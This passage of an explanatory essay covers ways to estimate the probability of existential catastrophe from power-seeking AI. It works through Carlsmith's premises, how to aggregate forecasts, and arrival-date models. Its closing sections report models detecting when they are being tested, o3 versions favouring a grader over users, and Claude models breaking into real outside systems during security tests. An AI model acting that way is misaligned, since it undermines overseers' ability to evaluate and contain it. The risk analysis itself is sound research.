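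Timelines matter much more to someone who thinks the later premises are nearly certain. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a three-premise version of the argument. He gave an 85% chance that APS systems become buildable by 2070, 95% that safe systems would be difficult to build, and 95% to catastrophe given both, for a total risk of 77%. The chance that APS systems do not become buildable by 2070 accounts for 15 of the remaining 23 points, and Soares says that most of his hope lies there. Because he puts the risk at 90% if APS systems become buildable by then, changing his timelines estimate by ten points changes the total by nine points, compared with 0.8 points for Carlsmith.

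### The claim that uncertainty lowers the risk

So far, each calculation has used one person's answers or changed one answer at a time. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which an economist using the name Froolow entered in a 2022 essay competition, varies all the premises at once. It concludes that accounting for uncertainty about the premises makes the risk far lower than most people in the field believe.

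Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's argument with two main changes. Froolow assumed that somebody invents AGI, which removed the timelines premise and the end date, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic. The results therefore estimate risk conditional on AGI being invented, so they should be compared with Carlsmith's 7.9%, not his 5.1%.

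The respondents' average answers ranged from 57% for the step in which AI disempowers nearly everyone to 97% for strong incentives. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one multiplied six answers, one per question, each from a respondent picked at random for that question. The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products was 1.6%. Just over half of the products were below 3%, so Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is that low.

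This is because low and high answers do not cancel out when we multiply them. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of the six is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it up to 1.3%. In a long enough chain, most random draws include at least one low answer.

This arithmetic is correct, but 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe. About 5% of the simulated products were 50% or higher. If each simulation represents a world we might be in, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 50%, or 2.5%, to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%.

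Someone who doesn't know which of the simulated probabilities is right should bet at the ordinary mean of those probabilities, as with the two experts who gave 1% and 10%. It is therefore a mistake to treat the geometric mean of odds as a fair betting price.

Froolow argues more convincingly that people should try to find out which world they are in. A government that learned it could easily contain a misbehaving AI would choose cheaper precautions. But this is a reason to do research, and it doesn't change today's estimate of the risk.

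### Why the mean stays put while the median falls

Martin, Chrisman and Englander reproduced Froolow's effect in their own model. They began with Carlsmith's six values and gradually widened the spread around each. The median of the product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed.

The reason follows from the definition of covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, with E standing for the mean,

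cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x])(y − E[y])] = E[xy] − E[x]E[y]

Rearranging this gives

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of their product is the product of their means. The same is true for any number of mutually independent factors. The spread of each factor doesn't affect the mean of the product.

An example with just two premises shows what happens to the median. Each premise has a mean of 50%, and the four combinations are equally likely.

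| Possible values for each premise | Products | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% or 80% | 4%, 16%, 16%, 64% | 25% | 16% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01%, 1%, 1%, 98% | 25% | 1% |

As the spread widens, three of the four products shrink, which lowers the median. The fourth grows just enough to keep the mean at 25%.

The mean does fall very slightly in Martin, Chrisman and Englander's model, because they held each premise's median fixed while widening its curve, which shifts the mean of a lopsided curve. When they held the means fixed instead, the effect disappeared. Froolow's survey also fits the formula. Multiplying the ordinary means of the respondents' answers gives 9.74%, and the ordinary mean of the 5,000 simulated products is 9.65%, so the simulation wasn't needed to find the mean.

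Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose that a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain ten billion civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. The paper estimates the probability that the number of civilisations is below one, and a wider spread makes that more likely. For AI, we want the probability of a catastrophe, which is the mean of the possible probabilities.

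### Turning the argument around

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* offers another sign that the falling median is no reason for comfort. It names the two framings behind Lifland's objection to Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, because a catastrophe needs every premise to be true. Soares favours a disjunctive model, in which any one of several things is enough for a catastrophe.

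With fixed numbers, negating Carlsmith's premises doesn't change the risk estimate, as his own positively worded version showed. But someone might believe a different story, in which humanity survives only if it solves two problems in time. If the chance of solving each problem is 50%, the chance of survival is 25% and the risk is 75%. If the chance of solving each is instead either 1% or 99%, as in the last row of the table, the median chance of survival falls to 1% and the median risk rises to 99%, while the mean risk is still 75%.

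Being less sure about how dangerous AI is doesn't change how dangerous it is. Yet admitting more uncertainty seems to make the world safer in one framing and more dangerous in the other, so neither result can be right as a general rule. The mean avoids this problem because it stays the same in both framings.

This leaves open which model is closer to the truth, and the choice can affect the estimate more than any single premise. Many organisations may build these systems, and a mistake by any one of them could be enough for a catastrophe, which supports a disjunctive model, where survival requires every step to go right. But people have often got through dangers without a plan that had to succeed at every step. Martin, Chrisman and Englander think an estimator should be uncertain about this choice too. Someone who gives 70% to a conjunctive model with a risk of 5%, and 30% to a disjunctive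 one with a risk of 50%, should put the total at 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 50%, or 18.5%. The total depends far more on the weight given to the disjunctive model than on whether the probability for timelines is 65% or 80%.

### Why medians do not multiply

Groups often publish only the median answer to each question, but the product of those medians can differ from the group's median for the overall risk. The superforecasters' final medians for the six premises, from May 2023, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median for the overall risk, which they gave as a separate answer, was 1%.

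This can happen even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 90% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives them 20% and 20%. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. Because each premise's median comes from a different mix of people, multiplying the medians can give a total that isn't typical of the group.

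The error can also go the other way. For the nine reviewers who answered every question, the medians multiply to 9.6%, while the median of their individual products is 3.5%. So there is no standard correction. If only the medians are available, the group's median for the overall risk is a better guide to its opinion than the product of the other medians.

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. The longer deadline for the catastrophe explains part of the difference from 1%, and the change from APS systems to AGI may explain some of it too. The same exercise has produced 0.2%, 1% and 2.4%, so anyone who quotes "the superforecasters' estimate" should say which one they mean.

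### When one person's answers go together

The mean of the product of two probabilities equals the product of their means only if their covariance is zero. In people's actual estimates, it usually isn't. Someone who expects safe systems to be hard to build often also expects the world to respond badly. Froolow's simulation removed this correlation by mixing answers from different respondents.

For example, multiplying Kokotajlo's answers together gives 44% and multiplying Thorstad's gives practically zero, so the mean is 22%. Averaging their answers to each premise before multiplying gives 4.4%. That is the mean we would get by shuffling their answers at random, which would typically produce views neither of them holds, such as Kokotajlo's answer on the difficulty of building safe systems combined with Thorstad's on disempowerment. Somebody who thinks one of the two is right, but doesn't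 know which, should say 22%.

For the nine reviewers, the product of the mean answers is 5.6%, and the mean of their own products is 11.2%. The covariance formula shows how much of the gap involves timelines. Let x be a reviewer's timelines credence and y the product of the other five answers. Then

mean total = 0.619 × 0.160 + 0.013 = 0.112

The 0.013 is the covariance. Reviewers with high timelines credences tend to give a higher conditional risk, but this adds only 1.3 percentage points. The rest of the gap comes from links among the five later premises.

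Readers of Froolow's essay raised this objection, and Froolow agreed that the method was vulnerable to correlated answers. Recalculating the survey without shuffling greatly changes the mean.

| Calculation from the survey of 42 people | Conditional risk |
|---|---|
| Shuffled answers, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Shuffled answers, ordinary mean | 9.7% |
| Each person's answers kept together, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
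| Each person's answers kept together, ordinary mean | 17.3% |

The geometric figures are also sensitive to a few extreme respondents. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raises the 1.6% to about 7%.

Shuffling distorts the range of opinion as well as the mean. Martin, Chrisman and Englander fitted a separate curve to the reviewers' answers for each premise and sampled from the curves independently. In the resulting distribution, half of all experts put the overall risk below 1%, and a tenth put it above 15%. Of the twelve reviewers themselves, only a third gave a total below 1%, and a quarter gave one above 15%.

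The same problem arises with one person's uncertainty about their own answers. When Carlsmith sampled each premise separately, he got a narrower range than his 1% to 40%, but he noted that sampling missed some correlations. If each of six premises has a 10% chance of being at its low end, the chance that all six are is one in a million if they vary independently, but one in ten if a single underlying question decides them all, such as how quickly AI improves once it reaches human level. The range of 1% to 40% may therefore better reflect his uncertainty.

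Some of the correlation between a person's answers may come from general optimism or pessimism, which shifts all of their answers in the same direction for no reason specific to each premise. If an estimator had good evidence of this, shuffling answers between people would remove some of the bias. Without such evidence, it is safer to keep each person's answers together, because that at least represents views that somebody holds.

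### Whether many steps push the total down

A more basic complaint is that splitting an argument into steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably be fatal, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It combines three weaknesses that Carlsmith also saw in his own estimate: updating too little on the earlier steps, neglecting other routes to the same outcome, and being reluctant to give extreme probabilities.

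The last of these alone can make the overall estimate much too low. Suppose the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, but an estimator feels that this would be overconfident and says 85%. The product falls from 74% to 38%. With three steps, it would fall only from 86% to 61%.

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog recently put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control at 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities: a 90% chance that people ever build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that AI can defeat humanity. Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this estimate had all three faults. He argued, for example, that it left out deliberate misuse, which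 the blogger himself put at 8%, and the possibility that one rogue system does the damage while most others behave well.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and had already defended himself against it, pointing out that he had conditioned each step on the ones before and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. That is a fair reply, and one of Harms's own examples supports it. If you ask whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and give each year 99% because it sounds reasonable, the total risk comes out at 63%. The many steps push the risk up here because survival requires all of them, so using many steps biases an estimate against whichever outcome needs every step.

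Carlsmith defended his six steps in a similar way. He argued that using fewer steps, or guessing the total directly, can hide how many things have to happen. A possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He also said that the six premises matched his main uncertainties, and that he would be much less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false.

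His three-premise version gives a little more evidence. It merges incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems into one step, at 35%, where the separate answers multiply to 32%. It merges the last three premises into another, at 20%, where the separate answers multiply to 25%. One step went up and the other went down, which is not what a strong bias against long arguments would produce. (The caution about this comparison still applies, since he already knew his first answer.)

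The number of steps also doesn't explain the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, because they can be compared on the same three premises. Carlsmith gives them 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%. Soares thought his own 77% was probably too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy, but correcting for that would widen the gap.

A practical test is to ask people for the total risk directly as well as step by step. Respondents in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly, while the product of their average answers to the steps was 18.7%. Those who considered themselves experts gave 39.1% directly and 29.6% in steps, and Kokotajlo gave 65% and 44%. The direct answers are 1.2 to 1.5 times as high in all three cases. This is consistent with a moderate downward bias from the steps, though the direct answers could be too high instead. A gap of that size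 is worth reporting but is small compared with the differences between people. If someone's direct answer were ten times the product, they would need to find out which premises they did not really believe, or which route to catastrophe the premises missed.

### What to report

An estimate is most useful when readers can examine its parts, so it should include the timelines credence and the conditional risk as well as their product. If it combines several people's estimates, each person's total should be calculated first, from their own answers. The mean of those totals is the probability for a reader who trusts everyone equally. The estimate should also include the median, as it should for the timelines premise alone.

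For the nine reviewers, such a report could read: "The reviewers' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to 44%, with a mean of 11% and a median of 3.5%. On average, they gave a 62% chance that such AI could be built by 2070, and a 16% chance of catastrophe if it could. They gave these answers in 2023 or earlier."

Anyone reporting the mean should also state how much it depends on a few people, because some readers may find those people's arguments weak. Without Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates, the mean falls from 11% to 3.9%.

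Separating timelines from conditional risk also makes the estimate easier to update. Someone who accepts the mean conditional risk of 16%, but now sees a 90% chance that the systems could be built by the date in question, gets an overall risk of about 14%. Further evidence of fast AI progress could then raise the total by less than two percentage points, unless the conditional risk also depends on when the systems arrive.

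## When the later steps depend on the arrival date

Fast AI progress raises the probability of the timelines premise and also brings the expected date closer. The later premises may be more likely to come true if people can build APS systems in 2028 than if they can't until 2065. A single probability for the timelines premise doesn't reflect this difference, because both dates count equally as "by 2070".

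The remedy is to divide the window into periods. For each period, the estimator multiplies the chance that the systems become buildable then by the risk if they do, and adds up the results:

overall risk = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ

Each a is the chance of arrival in one period, and these chances add up to the credence in the timelines premise. Each r is the risk conditional on arrival in that period. Here is an invented example.

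| Arrival | Chance | Risk given arrival then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 30% | 12% | 3.60% |
| 2036–2050 | 35% | 7% | 2.45% |
| 2051–2070 | 20% | 3% | 0.60% |
| Total | 85% | | 6.65% |

The overall risk is about 6.7%. If new evidence moves the 20 percentage points from the last period to the first, the overall risk rises to 0.50 × 12% + 0.35 × 7%, or about 8.5%, even though the credence in the premise is still 85%.

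Multiplying 85% by a conditional risk of 7.8% also gives the original answer. But that 7.8% is an average of the three periods' risks, weighted by the chance of arrival in each, and it rises to 9.9% when the dates move. An estimator who revised the dates but kept the 7.8% would miss the whole increase. If the risk is the same in every period, the single product gives the same answer as the sum, so there is no need to split the window.

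### Time to prepare and time left in the window

A lower risk for late arrival can have two causes. People may be better prepared by then, and there is also less of the window left for a catastrophe to happen in. It helps to split each r into two factors:

r = c × w

Here c is the probability that the systems ever cause an existential catastrophe if they arrive in that period, and w is the probability that such a catastrophe happens before the window closes.

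Suppose that a catastrophe, if one is coming, has a 10% chance of happening in each year after arrival, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the systems arrive at the end of 2031, 39 years remain until the end of 2070, so w is 1 − 0.9^39, or 98%. If they arrive at the end of 2060, ten years remain, and w is 65%. Dividing the example's 12% and 3% by these values gives eventual risks of 12.2% and 4.6%, so most of the difference between the 12% and the 3% comes from preparation.

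If catastrophes take longer to develop, with a 3% chance each year, the same 12% and 3% correspond to eventual risks of 17% and 11%. Most of the apparent safety of late arrival then comes from the end date, and people who get the systems in 2060 are only a little safer than people who get them in 2031.

Which figure to use depends on the question. Carlsmith asked about catastrophe by 2070, so r is the right figure for his question. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety should care about a catastrophe in 2071 as much as one in 2069, and should use c. Either way, it is best to ask forecasters for the risk within a fixed time after arrival, such as twenty years, so that the end date can't affect their answers.

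### Froolow's race model

Froolow, the economist who wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, also built a model in which the order of events matters. Carlsmith's argument resembles a hurdles race with one runner, where the only question is whether the runner clears every hurdle. Froolow added other runners, and whichever finishes first decides the outcome:

- Out-of-control AI follows steps like Carlsmith's, and each step takes time as well as having a probability. Froolow assumed that somebody invents the AI before 2070.
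- Alignment, meaning a solution so complete that the risk of out-of-control AI falls to zero, can arrive at any point in the race.
- An unrelated catastrophe can also end the race. A permanent totalitarian government could take over at any time, a pandemic or an asteroid could kill everyone after AI is invented, or people could deliberately use AI to cause a disaster.

The inputs for AI and alignment came from Froolow's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Respondents put the chance of catastrophe, given that somebody invents the AI, at 17.8%, including 9.7% for out-of-control AI. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Froolow asked the question, and their median date for alignment was 2060. Rates for the unrelated catastrophes came from published estimates.

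Froolow then ran thousands of races, drawing the dates for each at random from the survey answers. Every race used the same average probability for each step, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The conditional risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% in the version without dates to 6.7%.

The fall comes from using the full range of dates. With median dates alone, alignment always arrives a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment before catastrophe, and in some simulated races it wins. Not all of the missing 3.1 points are good news, because some of those races end in nuclear war or permanent tyranny instead. (Froolow once calls the change an "increase" of about 30%, but the figures show a decrease.)

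Froolow also fixed the date of invention and reran the model. The risk was roughly twice as high when the date was 2024 as when it was 2070. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, though Froolow doubted that the model was good enough to support such an exact figure.

The model treats alignment as a single step, though partial progress seems more likely and might be enough. It also doesn't account for the possibility that money or expertise holds back research more than time does, or that governments change their spending as the danger becomes clearer. The survey had two faults. It didn't ask respondents to assume that the catastrophe would happen by 2070, and when they gave no date for alignment, Froolow took this to mean they thought it was impossible. In an exploratory version of the model, Froolow also let people win the race by inventing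 a reliable test for misaligned AI, and the risk fell further.

A deeper problem is that the date of alignment in the model doesn't depend on the date of invention, so a later invention always gives researchers more time to solve alignment. Suppose researchers have a 3% chance of solving alignment each year from 2027, and a catastrophe would follow five years after the systems arrive. If the systems arrive in 2030, researchers have eight years, and the chance that they fail is 0.97^8, or 78%. If the systems arrive in 2060, researchers have 38 years, and the chance is 31%. But if only research on the dangerous systems themselves helps, researchers have five years in both cases, and the chance of failure is 86%. The model therefore can't show whether early arrival is more dangerous, because that depends on how much researchers can learn before the systems arrive.

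### Why early arrival might be more dangerous

The simplest argument is that people need time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo thinks delaying superintelligence would help society prepare and solve more of the problems it brings. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose postponing it to 2040. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

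Forethought gives more specific reasons for expecting a lower risk of AI takeover if companies automate AI research in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027. More money and people would have gone into safety, and eight to eighteen more years of science might have produced useful ideas. AI would also probably improve more slowly after its research was automated. The fastest ways to improve AI, such as better software, are likely to be automated first, and if each improvement is harder to make, AI research takes longer to automate and progress afterward is slower too. Slower improvement helps because many safety plans use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, which works poorly when the gap between them is large.

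The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives illustrative numbers for the value of time. In its scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75%. If regulators capped the risk each company could take, that chance might fall to about 40%.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a mathematical model around this example. It has two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model, and it depends on how much ability increases. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

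hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

H is the sum of the hazard over all the months, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. If companies pause for a year at the start and continue safety research, S grows by 1.03, which multiplies the later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36, and lowers H to 0.49. The pause itself adds about 0.02 of state hazard, which brings H to 0.51 and the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

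Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make the model reproduce the 40%, which is therefore not a finding. The model is more useful for showing what happens when only that productivity changes.

| Productivity of safety research | Full speed | With a one-year pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| ¾ of the original | 86% | 60% |
| Original | 75% | 40% |
| 1½ times | 51% | 15% |
| Twice | 32% | 6% |

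If safety research produced no useful knowledge, a delay would only add months of exposure, and slower progress would be more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. All these figures also concern a slowdown after AI can automate coding, so they don't show that reaching that point in 2045 is safer than reaching it in 2027.

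### Why early arrival might be safer

One counterargument is that fewer organisations could build the systems if they arrived soon. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns that by 2035 American export controls may have pushed China to build its own strong chip industry, and others may have overtaken today's leading AI companies. He adds that people who warn about AI may have lost credibility if years pass without the changes they predicted.

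More competitors could mean a faster race. In Gan's model, each company weighs the danger of going faster against the chance of winning a commercial prize. With three companies, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces H by at least about 0.083. With five, the same formula gives 0.125, because each company has more rivals to lose to and bears a smaller share of the danger. This assumes that extra companies don't change the industry's total hazard at a given level of research. The three companies race through the period in 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. A late arrival with five companies and no agreement could therefore be worse than an early one with three companies and a common rule.

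Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered another counterargument in 2023 when he argued that the safest combination was an early arrival followed by slow improvement. Chips get cheaper every year, so if the decisive methods come late, developers will already have enough hardware to scale them up very quickly. This argument was stronger before developers began spending so heavily on chips, and it also depends on what they do with the extra computing power. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that waits a year needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, for the research it had planned, and can put the rest into safety.

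The most persuasive counterargument is that safety research becomes much more useful once the dangerous systems are close. Amodei dismisses the 2023 proposal for a pause as premature because he thinks the models of that time were too weak to show much about alignment. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The AI Futures Project also thinks time late in the process is worth the most, because smarter AI can then help with alignment and governance.

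But this is a reason to go slowly near the end, which doesn't require an early start. The models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) often favour doing both, by moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before superintelligence. However, Bostrom is looking for the timing that is best for people alive today, many of whom would die of other causes during a long delay, so the best date in these models isn't necessarily the safest.

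Forethought adds that current AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing and so understands human values well. A later system might be trained differently, for example from scratch to win strategy games, and be harder to align. Forethought still thinks overall takeover risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

Forethought's numerical estimates are about how good the future would be if people avoid an AI takeover, and they follow a different pattern. Its two forecasters both rated a future with automated AI research in 2035 about 30% to 50% better than one with it in 2027, and 55% to 90% better than one with it in 2045. They worried mainly about rule by a tiny group if automation came early, and about the growing influence of authoritarian governments if it came late. They admitted that they might have ranked the dates differently with a slightly different model,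 or even on a different day. These figures don't belong in r, which covers only catastrophes that AI causes by seeking power.

### How quickly the risk could fall

People who agree that a delay reduces risk still disagree about how long it has to be. Amodei suggests that slowing down could allow another year or two for safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years and would probably require an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much too short. If Amodei is right, r could be much lower for 2030 than for 2028, whereas Lifland's view implies that those two years would make little difference without a long slowdown.

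Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that, in Bostrom's models, only an intermediate rate of safety progress justifies a long delay. If progress is very fast, the risk soon falls anyway, and if it is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk. In both cases r would be nearly the same for most of the window, so the estimator could use a single conditional risk for all but the first few years.

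The speed of improvement after arrival may matter more than the arrival date. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that disagreement about AI risk is still mostly about timelines, even though many people who aren't very worried now expect AGI within ten years. If so, the main disagreement must be about what happens after AGI. An estimator can include this by splitting a period into two cases, fast and slow improvement. The 12% risk in the first example could come from a 60% chance of fast improvement with a risk of 16%, and a 40% chance of slow improvement with a risk of 6%.

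### What the LEAP panel expects

The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked forecasters how the risk depends on the speed of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the slow scenario has AI as a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one AI matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then. The question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

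| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The end date makes a large difference even if the AI arrives early. In the rapid scenario, an estimate that stopped at 2050 would leave out half of the century's risk.

Experts also put the risk by 2100 five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since smaller disasters might lead governments to act first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it does, a 50% chance that this happens by 2035. Together these imply about a 31% chance of a warning on that scale by 2035.

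The fivefold difference probably overstates how much preparation matters, because highly capable AI might never arrive in the slow scenario. Suppose such AI has a 60% chance of arriving later in the century, typically around 2060, and that nearly all of the 2% risk comes from cases where it does. The risk given late arrival is then 2% ÷ 0.60, or 3.3%. That covers only the forty years to 2100, while the rapid scenario's 10% covers seventy. Interpolating between the rapid scenario's figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a risk of about 7% for the first forty years after 2030. On these assumptions, early arrival is only about twice as risky as late arrival over the same length of time.

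The panel's question also differs from Carlsmith's, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors in control, or AI could take control without killing that many people. These forecasts also don't show what a deliberate slowdown would achieve. Rapid progress by 2030 would suggest that powerful AI is easy to build, and perhaps easy to keep improving, which would make the world more dangerous for reasons that a delay might not remove. The estimator should include all of those reasons in the sum over arrival periods, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know the effect of the delay alone.

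### Choosing a risk for each period

The table below shows the results of combining the arrival chances from the first example (30%, 35% and 20%) with four sets of conditional risks, before and after moving the last period's 20 percentage points to the first period.

| Risk for early, middle and late arrival | Original dates | Earlier dates |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, 7%, 3% | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| 10%, 7%, 5% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
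| 8%, 8%, 8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 3%, 7%, 12% | 5.8% | 4.0% |

The second row, where the risk halves from the first period to the last, seems the best default. It is close to the adjusted LEAP figures and to the halving in Froolow's model, although both depend on uncertain assumptions. Some advance preparation must be useful, and the arguments for early arrival are mostly about particular ways a delay could go wrong. Assuming a steeper fall would require a reason to think that research done decades ahead will still apply to the systems people eventually build.

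Someone who expects more competitors and worse methods in later decades might choose the last row. That person should lower their estimate of the total risk when they read news of faster AI progress, even though the news makes early arrival more likely. Two people can therefore read the same news, agree about the dates and revise their overall estimates in opposite directions.

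## Updating the estimate and judging whether the threshold has been crossed

An estimator who reads about a new AI result has to decide how much it should change the probability of the timelines premise. By December 2026 the results are strong enough that people may already be able to build APS systems, in which case the premise no longer needs a forecast. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that the AI of the time didn't plan, had no strategic awareness, or both, which is much harder to claim about today's AI.

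### Advanced capability

An APS system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, and must come close to fully automating them.

AI has now solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem using about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). It is less clear whether this counts as full automation. People had posed both problems, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.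 A theorem about fluid flow also gives its owner little power, so these proofs matter here mainly as evidence about AI's ability to do scientific research in general.

Hacking clearly brings power. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 new software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, and finding one is just the first step of a break-in, but AI can also carry out the later steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Hacking is probably the field where AI comes closest to meeting the condition, although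 four break-ins don't show that it outperforms the best human teams.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did work at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3% of them. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Progress has been very fast, but the index is a poor test of the APS definition. It covers ordinary paid work, which an APS system need not be able to do, so a score of 41.3% doesn't show that the condition fails. It also compares AI with a competent professional instead of the best one, so even a score of 100% wouldn't prove that the condition holds.

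AI research is a better test, because research is one of the fields that bring power and the companies measure it closely. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, the model used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own system as a "research intern" that does well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

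### Planning and strategic awareness

Today's agents easily meet the planning condition. Programs that plan moves in a board game already met it in 2021, and an agent that spends days on a research task has to choose its steps by what they will achieve.

But its plans often fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. Naam's figures are harsher because they require success 80% of the time. His benchmark-based estimate for the best models of early September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure is only about 12 minutes. A system that plans unreliably is still planning, so these failures count against the capability condition, not this one.

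Strategic awareness is harder to judge. The best evidence is that models recognise when people are testing them. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) had AI agents explore 19 tests of whether a model behaves well and 36 tests of what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. In a UK government test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its behaviour (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

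A model that notices this has a fairly accurate picture of its own situation. To meet the definition, that picture must also cover the effects of gaining and losing power, and the system must use it in choosing what to do. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, come closer to testing that. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted, so a belief about who hands out rewards did affect the model's behavior.

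The incidents at Anthropic are evidence against strategic awareness. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A system that misjudges something so basic will also misjudge many consequences of its actions. But the standard only requires predicting those consequences about as well as a human, and people make similar mistakes. On balance, the best current systems probably have strategic awareness, at least some of the time.

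### Whether the threshold has been crossed

Few people argue about this in Carlsmith's terms. The nearest public dispute is over whether AI has begun to drive its own development.

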